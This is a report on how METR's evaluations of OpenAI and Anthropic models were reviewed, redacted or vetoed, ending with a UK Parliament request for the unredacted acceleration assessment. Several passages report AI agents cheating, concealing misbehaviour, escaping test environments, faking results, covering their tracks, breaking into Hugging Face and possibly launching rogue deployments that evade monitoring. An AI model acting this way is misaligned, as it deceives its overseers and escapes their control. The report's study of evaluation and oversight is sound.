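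## Publication terms in METR's earlier work with AI companies

METR had published work based on companies' confidential material for more than a year before October 2026, and it usually stated the terms, which can be compared with those of the Anthropic arrangement. Some of the arrangement was not new. METR had already published severe criticism of Anthropic's reasoning and released a report that no company had the right to approve.

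### OpenAI's right of approval

METR attached a "Note on independence" to its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, because OpenAI had reviewed the text before publication. Replying to a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had taken out:

- details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions that METR asks a company to confirm
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
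- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August

Sato wrote that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought the review was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight.

METR described OpenAI's power over publication more exactly in November 2025, when it evaluated the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval" of METR's post. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about risk. METR said it had made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone. It could freely publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block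 conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight they could rely on.

That right amounted to a veto over part of the evaluation, including some of METR's reasoning. METR wanted an upper limit on how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. It measures capability by "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, and METR settled on 20 hours as a conservative limit. To set the limit, METR had to assume how long OpenAI might have been using similar models internally before release, and it chose 60 days. It later received confidential information that made it more confident in the limit. In its table of OpenAI's assurances, METR wrote only that OpenAI had shared confidential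 information related to these assumptions, so readers don't learn what the information was.

METR had a reasonable case for accepting these terms. Companies share more technical detail if they can stop it from leaking, and METR wanted to try out third-party evaluation "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". An evaluator that had insisted on full independence in 2025 might have got much less access. But an informal understanding lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it, and a company is most likely to abandon it when the findings are unfavorable.

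OpenAI still had its right of approval in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and published an almost identical note. OpenAI approved the post even though it reported that METR had detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software set-up, and that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. But METR also saw the discovery of these problems as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would notice worse ones, which probably made the post easier to approve.

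### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

In its early work with METR, by contrast, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models were safe enough, and METR reviewed the argument. This meant Anthropic might remove material from both its own report and METR's review.

The first of these reports covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that the models would act autonomously in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. As METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records, Anthropic gave METR the report with and without its planned redactions and asked for public comment on them under four headings:

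- **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency
- **Materiality:** whether any of the removed information affected METR's substantive disagreements with the report

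METR found the redactions relatively small and reasonable. They covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the status of some internal research. METR also confirmed that the public report marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers could be fairly sure that Anthropic had not cut anything else without marking it.

Some of the removed information mattered to METR's assessment. METR asked Anthropic to summarise its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that Opus 4.1 was not dramatically more capable than Opus 4. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), along with some details on how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. The estimate itself stayed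 secret, which METR thought was appropriate, though it had not been able to verify the estimate directly.

METR also could not publish Anthropic's answers to its assurance checklist, but it could describe what had happened to one of them. Anthropic had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. A model that is penalised for what it writes there may learn to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Readers of METR's appendix could therefore learn, without seeing the answers themselves, that a company's assurance had been unreliable on an important point and that the problem was found only after a follow-up question.

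Anthropic checked METR's text before publication because the two had a mutual non-disclosure agreement, and it made no changes. METR again had an informal understanding that the check was only for confidential information. METR did not say whether Anthropic could have blocked METR's review altogether.

For the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) states in an appendix that Anthropic had a general veto over publication because the process was still a pilot. Anthropic could also redact the review, and METR could disclose whether it had. The only change METR made was to reword one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor in training and scale. None of METR's major conclusions depended on the missing detail. METR added that it aimed to limit future publication reviews to redactions, with no general veto.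 The terms Anthropic announced in October, seven months later, met that aim.

Using the veto in March would have been awkward because Anthropic had let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If no review had appeared, journalists would have known to ask why.

The five redactions that METR judged in March were all in Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had cited "public safety reasons" for one passage, and METR thought "public safety and operational security reasons" would be more accurate. METR also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. But METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the things it told METR privately and never put in the report, which were kept from the public without being redacted.

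METR partly made up for this by putting some of those facts in its own review. For example, Anthropic told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological issues, and Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than reported. METR published this and added that it now thought other experiments in the report were slightly more likely to have undetected problems. Anthropic had the power to veto the review but let METR publish it with that remark.

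METR also changed what it published. For the pilot report, it published only its final review, with nine minor issues and three significant ones, and a footnote giving the counts from an earlier version, 17 minor and six significant. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) released its reviews of both the 11 February draft and the revised 3 March version, and recommended the earlier one. METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from the later review after Anthropic revised its text. Publishing both reviews shows readers what the evaluator thought before the company had a chance to respond, which is useful when a company has months to fix a report in private.

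### An adverse review in May 2026

In its 8 May 2026 review of the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) made its harshest published judgment of Anthropic's reasoning from this period: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

Anthropic had rated the risk as very low, partly because of a survey about how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was poor. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it, which could also be dangerous.

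METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research.

So an adverse judgment could reach the public before October 2026. METR didn't state in its summary of the review whether Anthropic still had the veto it had in March. If so, Anthropic chose not to use it. But this criticism was fairly easy for a company to tolerate, because METR agreed that the model was safe in the relevant respect and Anthropic could quickly fix a miscounted survey answer. A finding of high risk would have been a much harder test, and under a veto METR could not have promised readers that it would publish one.

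### The Frontier Risk Report and the silent exit

The *Frontier Risk Report*, also from May 2026, was METR's own assessment rather than a review of a company's argument. METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it.

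METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication, explicitly as a notice, not a request for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

No company could veto the public report, but each could keep findings about itself out of it by leaving the pilot. A company could leave silently, for any reason, at any time before it approved the release of non-public information. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had influenced this design, and it did not present the pilot as robust accountability.

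Because a company could withdraw silently after reading METR's private report, it could keep unfavorable findings out of the public one. For example, if the private report stated that a company's agents could easily evade its monitoring, the company could withdraw and never appear in the public report as a participant. METR could presumably still discuss the company's released models using public evidence, but not what it had learned inside the company. The public report would look complete even though it covered only the remaining companies.

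The silent exit gave companies more protection from public notice than Anthropic's veto in March had. In that case, METR was free to say that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed that something was missing after a veto. Four companies stayed in, and readers cannot know whether a fifth took part and left silently.

The companies that stayed could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. But it noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgment. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's key claims without any note in the text. By contrast, readers of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report could see where every redaction was.

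METR still published plenty of unflattering material. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping test environments, faking results and trying to cover their tracks. The companies could have withheld their own non-public evidence about such incidents. It's unclear whether they approved its release because they valued openness or because leaving out incidents that other companies admitted to would have looked worse if the omission were discovered later.

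### Sharing findings after an incident

Publication terms are harder to agree on after an incident, because the company may face legal claims and other people may urgently need to know what happened. On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR published the proposal *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to METR's *Updates* page, the proposal outlines the questions an investigation should answer, the access it might require and how investigators should share their findings.

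METR wanted independent researchers to lead investigations into the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder reports that researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggested narrower initial ones to give the public basic facts sooner. This would reduce delays, which a right to publish doesn't prevent on its own, but people might remember the first, limited account instead of the full one.

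METR was working inside OpenAI by the following evening. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work at a high level, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR does not mention a right of approval like the one in its GPT-5.6 Sol note two months earlier.

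METR and OpenAI agreed on wording to describe the redactions, so OpenAI had a say in the descriptions. METR also used its redaction statement to tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe, and it reported no such removals.

Some of OpenAI's redactions were easy to see. METR's private report quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public report to 30, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets, which let readers tell paraphrases from quotations. Paraphrases are still worse evidence, particularly when the question is what an agent intended.

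OpenAI also commented on matters unrelated to confidentiality, and METR edited structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR had said that it made no changes to tone in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol notes, which OpenAI formally had to approve. So in this case, OpenAI did not have less effect on the wording after it lost the right to approve the text.

### What changed in October 2026

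The table shows who could block or redact each piece of work and what METR could disclose. It omits METR's July proposal because the proposal was not an agreement with any company.

| Work | Company's power over publication | What METR could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI reviewed the text | The kinds of material removed, and that its conclusions were unaffected |
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed the text; METR mentions no explicit veto | Its view of the redactions in Anthropic's report |
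| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the text and could block conclusions that depended on non-public information | OpenAI's right of approval, and findings based only on what had become public |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Anthropic could redact or veto | That a review was under way, whether Anthropic had redacted it, and its view of the redactions in Anthropic's report |
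| Automated R&D section, May 2026 | Not stated in METR's summary | An adverse judgment, in original and updated versions |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Companies could redact their own non-public information or leave silently, but not approve the report | Redactions it considered highly relevant |
| OpenAI incident investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Scope and terms, and redactions in agreed wording |

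The clearest change from the March review was that Anthropic gave up its veto in October. Anthropic could also have left the *Frontier Risk Report* unnoticed. It might still be able to end the October arrangement, but because it announced that arrangement publicly, people would notice if the reports stopped.

In 2025 and March 2026, METR told readers whether Anthropic was justified in removing passages from Anthropic's own reports. The October terms also allowed METR to criticise redactions that Anthropic made to METR's reports. Anthropic probably found this easier to accept because METR had already commented on two sets of redactions without revealing their contents.

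Anthropic had given METR inside access before October 2026. According to METR's list of publications, in March 2026 one of its staff members spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents by attacking them, and found several new vulnerabilities. The October arrangement gave access to more people and had no fixed end date.

The limit on redactions is the hardest term to call an improvement. Anthropic's narrow categories seem much stricter than OpenAI's power in August to remove any non-public information, but METR described Anthropic's power over the November reports in nearly the same words. The greater access also gave Anthropic more to redact. METR's March review mostly covered a document that Anthropic intended to publish, and rewording one issue was enough to protect Anthropic's secrets. An assessment based on what six people see inside the company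 consists largely of information Anthropic has never made public.

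## METR's October and November 2026 reports and their redactions

METR's first report after Anthropic announced an arrangement without a veto came out five days later, on 20 October 2026, under older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could block publication of the review or redact any part of it. They had taken on the work before the announcement, without the access it describes, and expected different terms to govern future work.

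In the reviewed section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low.

Anthropic redacted nothing in the review, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was reading it. METR made minor wording changes after feedback from Anthropic, and improved part of its methodology.

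The October review was published in full, although Anthropic could have blocked it. The assessment METR published two weeks later, with no mention of a veto, lost most of its best evidence to redactions. This is probably because the October review contained very little that Anthropic needed to protect. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

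### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The acceleration assessment of 5 November was a much bigger job. METR's staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or roughly six months of one person's work. The staff held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and used the free tokens Anthropic provided mostly to analyse data.

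METR called its access to Anthropic's internal data "unprecedented". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The list includes measurements from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and from reinforcement learning, which later rewards the model for doing tasks well. Anthropic also offered figures for the compute it used in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would score. METR also saw data on headcount and on how much staff used AI.

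Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic provided for them. This seems a reasonable choice for a study of the company's pace, since rerunning years of benchmarks would have taken much of the eleven weeks. But it means METR trusted Anthropic's records to some extent, and readers who can't see those records also have to trust METR's reading of them.

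METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic did not veto or redact a finding, because there was none yet, but readers still don't learn how the compute was split. METR did disclose that the check had been planned and dropped.

METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

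### The estimate of twice the earlier pace

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or to 3. Most, but not all, of the team supported the estimate of two.

"Well-specified" tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade automatically, such as fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR was much less sure about "messy" work, where success is hard to define. Deciding which experiment is worth running is messy in this sense, and it is a large part of research.

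The published evidence for the estimate comes mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. When models' scores are plotted over time, the slope shows how fast the models are improving. METR found that the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times as steep as before, which means Anthropic has made about two years' worth of progress at its earlier rate in one year.

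METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, Brinsa reports. This let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the ones it did.

Those internal models are some of the most useful evidence in the assessment. Mowshowitz points out that they make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, as someone who looked only at public models could. They also raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in the system card (the document published with a new model) for one of Anthropic's Haiku models. Outsiders could not have learned this on their own, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

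The figure of 1.9 is still uncertain. METR gave it a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions needed to put easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. When METR varied its analysis, including its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, it got figures from 1.1, which would hardly count as an acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

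METR's estimate was only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The first explanation would be a good reason to lower the estimate of 1.9, while the second seems to leave it roughly unchanged.

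The estimate might be too high for other reasons. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, so a return to normal would look like a speed-up. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get nearly everything right, which makes it harder to measure how much better a new one is.

The benchmarks alone would support a claim that Anthropic has probably sped up, and perhaps doubled its pace. METR also based its judgment on evidence it could not publish.

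METR doesn't seem to have gone looking for this result, which counts in favour of that judgment. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and he was surprised that they hadn't. Evaluators are more credible when private data changes their minds than when it confirms what they already thought, but it would still be better to see the data.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

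A company can speed up by hiring more people, buying more computers or having a run of good ideas. It can also speed up because its AI is doing more of the research, which is the worrying explanation.

METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80 percent, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. It is easier to see what the guess implies with some rough arithmetic. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, then 80 percent of the increase is 0.8, and without AI's help Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. If the true pace is only 1.3, AI is adding about a quarter of the old pace, and if it is 3, AI is adding 1.6 times the old pace. (This assumes that the share stays at 80 percent throughout and that the causes simply add up, neither of which is likely to be exactly true.)

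METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, although more compute has been the usual explanation for better models. METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later.

The 80 percent therefore can't come from the benchmark trend. The trend shows a single faster slope from October 2025 onwards, but it doesn't show what was causing it at any given time. METR had to get the share from other information, and the public has seen only part of it.

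The published evidence is fairly weak. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now try far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the main cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI.

Anthropic staff also voted with emoji in informal Slack polls. Their average estimate for October was that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work roughly twelvefold. METR gave this estimate very little weight. Even if it were accurate, the company's pace might only have doubled, since someone who writes the code for an experiment in half an hour instead of a day may have to wait just as long for the training run.

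METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the core of model training on its own. So in October 2026, AI was mostly helping people do research. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

### The evidence table

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR saw but could not discuss publicly consisted of key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The assessment also gives no figures for how much individual stages of training have sped up or for AI's share in each stage.

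Once METR had ruled out compute as the cause of the benchmark trend, the obvious candidate was algorithmic progress, which is improvement that comes from better methods. An estimate of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving could have shown whether the trend reflected better research or something less interesting, such as training that happened to suit the benchmarks.

The "key intermediate measures" are harder to identify. They presumably track something between researchers' daily work and the finished model's scores, such as the time from an idea to a result. Such measures would be the strongest evidence linking AI's help to the faster pace, which is the step in METR's argument that readers are least able to check.

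The redaction of the bottleneck analysis probably matters most. METR reported that it found no bottlenecks, such as a shortage of compute or good data, and no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the bottleneck finding, which depends heavily on how and where METR looked. A reader who thinks that compute will soon hold Anthropic back can't tell whether METR considered that argument and had a good answer to it, or missed it.

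Readers know that METR saw forecasts of a future model's results, but not what those forecasts were. They could have shown whether Anthropic expected the faster pace to continue.

METR said that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Because this evidence had done the most to persuade METR, the published case for its conclusions is probably weaker than the case METR saw. Some of the redacted evidence may also have pointed against those conclusions, since METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of it. METR's statement doesn't mean that most of the report is redacted, or that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR looked at. A good deal of evidence remains, including scores for unreleased models and candid remarks by staff.

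Anthropic redacted more than supporting detail. In a post on X that Mowshowitz quotes, METR wrote that the redactions included some of the "key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk". For those findings, the right to redact had much the same effect as a veto.

METR stated that the table, together with descriptions in the text, covers every redaction that was important for its conclusions. That is a stronger assurance than it gave in its *Frontier Risk Report* in May, where it noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that METR has told them about every important omission. But METR conceded that they would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

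Cotra's standard is that a careful reader should be able to assess the evidence about as well as the evaluator can. The estimate from the benchmarks meets this standard reasonably well, but it is poorly met by the claims about AI's share and bottlenecks, which bear most directly on what might happen next.

### Anthropic's reason

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa observes that METR reported this explanation without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on X. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought the redacted details were commercially valuable and could show competitors how to speed up.

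This reason best justifies Anthropic's removal of the figures on individual stages of training. If AI had sped up reinforcement learning a lot and pretraining hardly at all, a competitor who learned this would know where to put its effort. An analysis of bottlenecks could be just as useful to a competitor, because it would show which obstacles Anthropic had overcome.

The risk of accelerating competitors is a weaker reason to redact an overall estimate of algorithmic progress. A competitor that read how much faster Anthropic's methods were improving would learn that it was behind, but not how to catch up. It might respond by trying harder, but the headline figure of two, which Anthropic did not redact, would have the same effect. Forecasts of a future model's scores would also be little help in building it. They would be of great interest to investors, and Chan and Huamani reported that Anthropic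 was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Anthropic didn't give this as a reason for the redactions, and it may not have been one, but a company in its position would have had concerns besides accelerating competitors.

Outsiders can't judge how much a competitor could learn from the redacted passages without seeing them. METR has seen them, and according to Сизов's report of the announcement, it is allowed to say whether it thinks a redaction is justified. METR's judgment on each kind of evidence in the table would be more informative than speculation about Anthropic's motives.

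### Narrow categories or any non-public information

In both November reports, METR described Anthropic's redaction right as covering "any non-public information". The announced terms, however, allow redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. Under METR's description, Anthropic could remove nearly everything METR learned in its eleven weeks except the conclusions, while under the announced terms most of the evidence should be safe from redaction.

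The explanation may be that METR and Anthropic kept to an earlier agreement. METR began the assessment on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay promised employee-like access and about nine weeks before Anthropic announced the terms, so the two must have agreed on something by then. Only the last two weeks of the work came after the announcement.

Some further evidence supports this. OpenAI had almost the same right when METR investigated the Hugging Face incident in late July and August, so METR may have been generally accepting such terms from companies that summer. METR also wrote that Anthropic had the right "as part of this assessment", which suggests the terms were agreed for a single project.

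Anthropic still had its veto in the review of 20 October, so old terms could still apply after the announcement. That doesn't settle whether they applied in November. Jurkovic and colleagues distinguished their own work, which began before the announcement, from future engagements under different terms. The acceleration assessment fits neither description well, because it was already under way when they wrote this and involved far more access than they had.

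The November assessment also seems to have had better terms than the October review. METR stated in October that Anthropic could veto the review, but in November it mentioned only a right to redact. Since METR had disclosed the earlier veto, it would likely have disclosed another, so there probably wasn't one in November. Brinsa likewise writes that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. If that is right, the November terms matched the announcement in having no veto but gave Anthropic a much broader right to redact.

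The announced terms may instead have applied, with one category being something like "commercially sensitive research", which METR loosely summarised as "any non-public information". Such looseness would be out of character for an organisation that has publicly corrected the label on one of Anthropic's redactions. METR also linked its right to disclose redactions to the principles it published on 14 October, which shows that at least some of its description reflects the newer rules. But METR may have been citing those principles as a written version of something the two sides had agreed on earlier.

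Neither organisation appears to have said publicly which terms governed the assessment, but the older terms seem more likely. If so, the November redactions are weaker evidence than they seem of how the announced arrangement will work.

The redactions are still some evidence about Anthropic. The assessment describes conditions in October, and METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October, so Anthropic probably made most of its redactions after the announcement. By then it had told the public that narrow categories were enough to protect its secrets, and it could have kept to those categories in November even if the older agreement allowed more. Either the evidence it removed fell within those categories, in which case they are not very narrow, or Anthropic used a broader power that it had just agreed to do without.

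METR's next assessment of this kind should help to settle whether the categories limit what Anthropic can redact, provided the work begins after 15 October. If METR again writes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, it will be hard to believe that they do.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold

The second report of 5 November is a better test of whether unwelcome conclusions were published. In it, METR reviewed the automated R&D section of Anthropic's August Risk Report and found that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold, but that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

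The August report had given the public a different impression. Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases and that AI had made its research significantly faster, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time. According to the public report, Anthropic believed that AI had sped up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

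Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

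Anthropic's public sentence was not false. Its best guess was below two, and it said so. But a reader of the public version would have come away thinking that the company was comfortably short of the mark, while the company itself thought it might have passed it. Anthropic's repeated references to a factor of two suggest that the early warning threshold lies at or near that point. (The threshold was fairly new, as Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous Risk Report.)

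METR's headline estimate doesn't prove Anthropic wrong here. Although both involve the number two, METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace in 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic compared its pace with AI to what its pace would be without AI. On the rough arithmetic above, if a company moves at 2 with AI and 1.2 without it, AI speeds it up by a factor of about 1.7, still below Anthropic's factor of two. METR's criticism of the August report therefore depends on what Anthropic had written in private, which outsiders know only because METR was free to disclose it.

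Of everything METR published in these weeks, Anthropic had most reason to dislike the finding that its public account of a safety threshold was more reassuring than its private one. The finding that its models were improving twice as fast was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, but it also supported his argument and was unlikely to put off investors. Anthropic had also been moving towards that finding in public, and by late September it had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The finding about the threshold had no such upside. The broad redaction right would have let Anthropic remove the 1.97 and the sentence from the private report, because both were non-public, but it removed neither.

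This is good evidence that Anthropic did not use redactions to hide embarrassing material, at least in this case. It also fits Anthropic's stated reason, because a competitor gains nothing from knowing how Anthropic hedged an estimate in July.

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy looked as if it had already been crossed, going by the policy and her colleagues' assessment. METR's team had said only that this was "plausible", and only for the models of mid-July. Cotra drew a stronger conclusion from the published text, which suggests that the redactions had not made the report useless for judging whether the threshold had been crossed.

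The review was weak as a warning because it came late. Anthropic's public report was out by 14 August, and METR's correction came twelve weeks later. In the meantime, anyone who relied on the public version had the more reassuring account, including the legislators and journalists who were then debating whether to slow AI down. Anthropic had also moved on to newer models, including Opus 5.5, which METR had evaluated before its release in September. An early warning threshold is useful only if people learn promptly that a company has crossed it. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would make in twelve weeks the progress that used to take almost six months.

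## The UK Parliament's request for the unredacted report

METR's table showed readers of the acceleration assessment what kinds of evidence Anthropic had removed. On 27 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked to see the evidence itself. Its chair, Liam Byrne, sent the request to Anthropic's Pip White and gave the company until 4 December to respond.

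Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne asked for the unredacted report and an explanation of the basis for each redaction. The committee would accept the missing material in a form other than the original document. Faisal also reports that Anthropic received the unredacted text on 22 October, two weeks before METR published the redacted version.

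The request came out of an inquiry into AI safety. On 13 October, two days before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, the committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, as it recorded in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The inquiry's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), was published on 18 November and listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. METR's assessment was a rare example of such verification, but the MPs could read only the version Anthropic had redacted.

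Byrne also raised the redactions with the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November. In the transcript, published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Byrne mistakenly said the missing evidence was about how Anthropic uses "AI to keep AI safe". METR had studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Burnham had just set out four principles for AI, including that developers should be open with governments and the public about risks, and that independent experts, possibly embedded in the labs, should check how developers manage those risks. He told Byrne that he had been talking directly to the leading labs, including Anthropic, and that some people in the AI world thought intervention was needed.

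### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic answered on the day of the deadline. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the company was "not able to provide" either the unredacted report or the omitted information. This refusal ruled out the other forms of access the committee had said it would accept.

White explained all the redactions in one sentence, saying that the information was confidential, highly commercially sensitive, and could accelerate other AI developers. The committee learned little from this that METR had not already published. White did not say which reason applied to which passage, or connect any redaction to the categories Anthropic had announced in October. Anthropic could have said more without revealing anything confidential. For example, it could have told the committee that it removed one set of figures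 because they show where AI helps most in training, and another because they come from forecasts of an unreleased model.

The emphasis had also changed slightly. The explanation that METR quoted on 5 November mentioned only the risk of accelerating other developers, which Anthropic can present as a safety concern. White put commercial sensitivity first. (Sam McCandlish had already said on X that the details were commercially valuable, so this was not a new admission.)

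In other respects, White conceded a lot. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, accepted that the redactions make them hard to verify, considered the findings serious, and thought it right for the committee to examine them.

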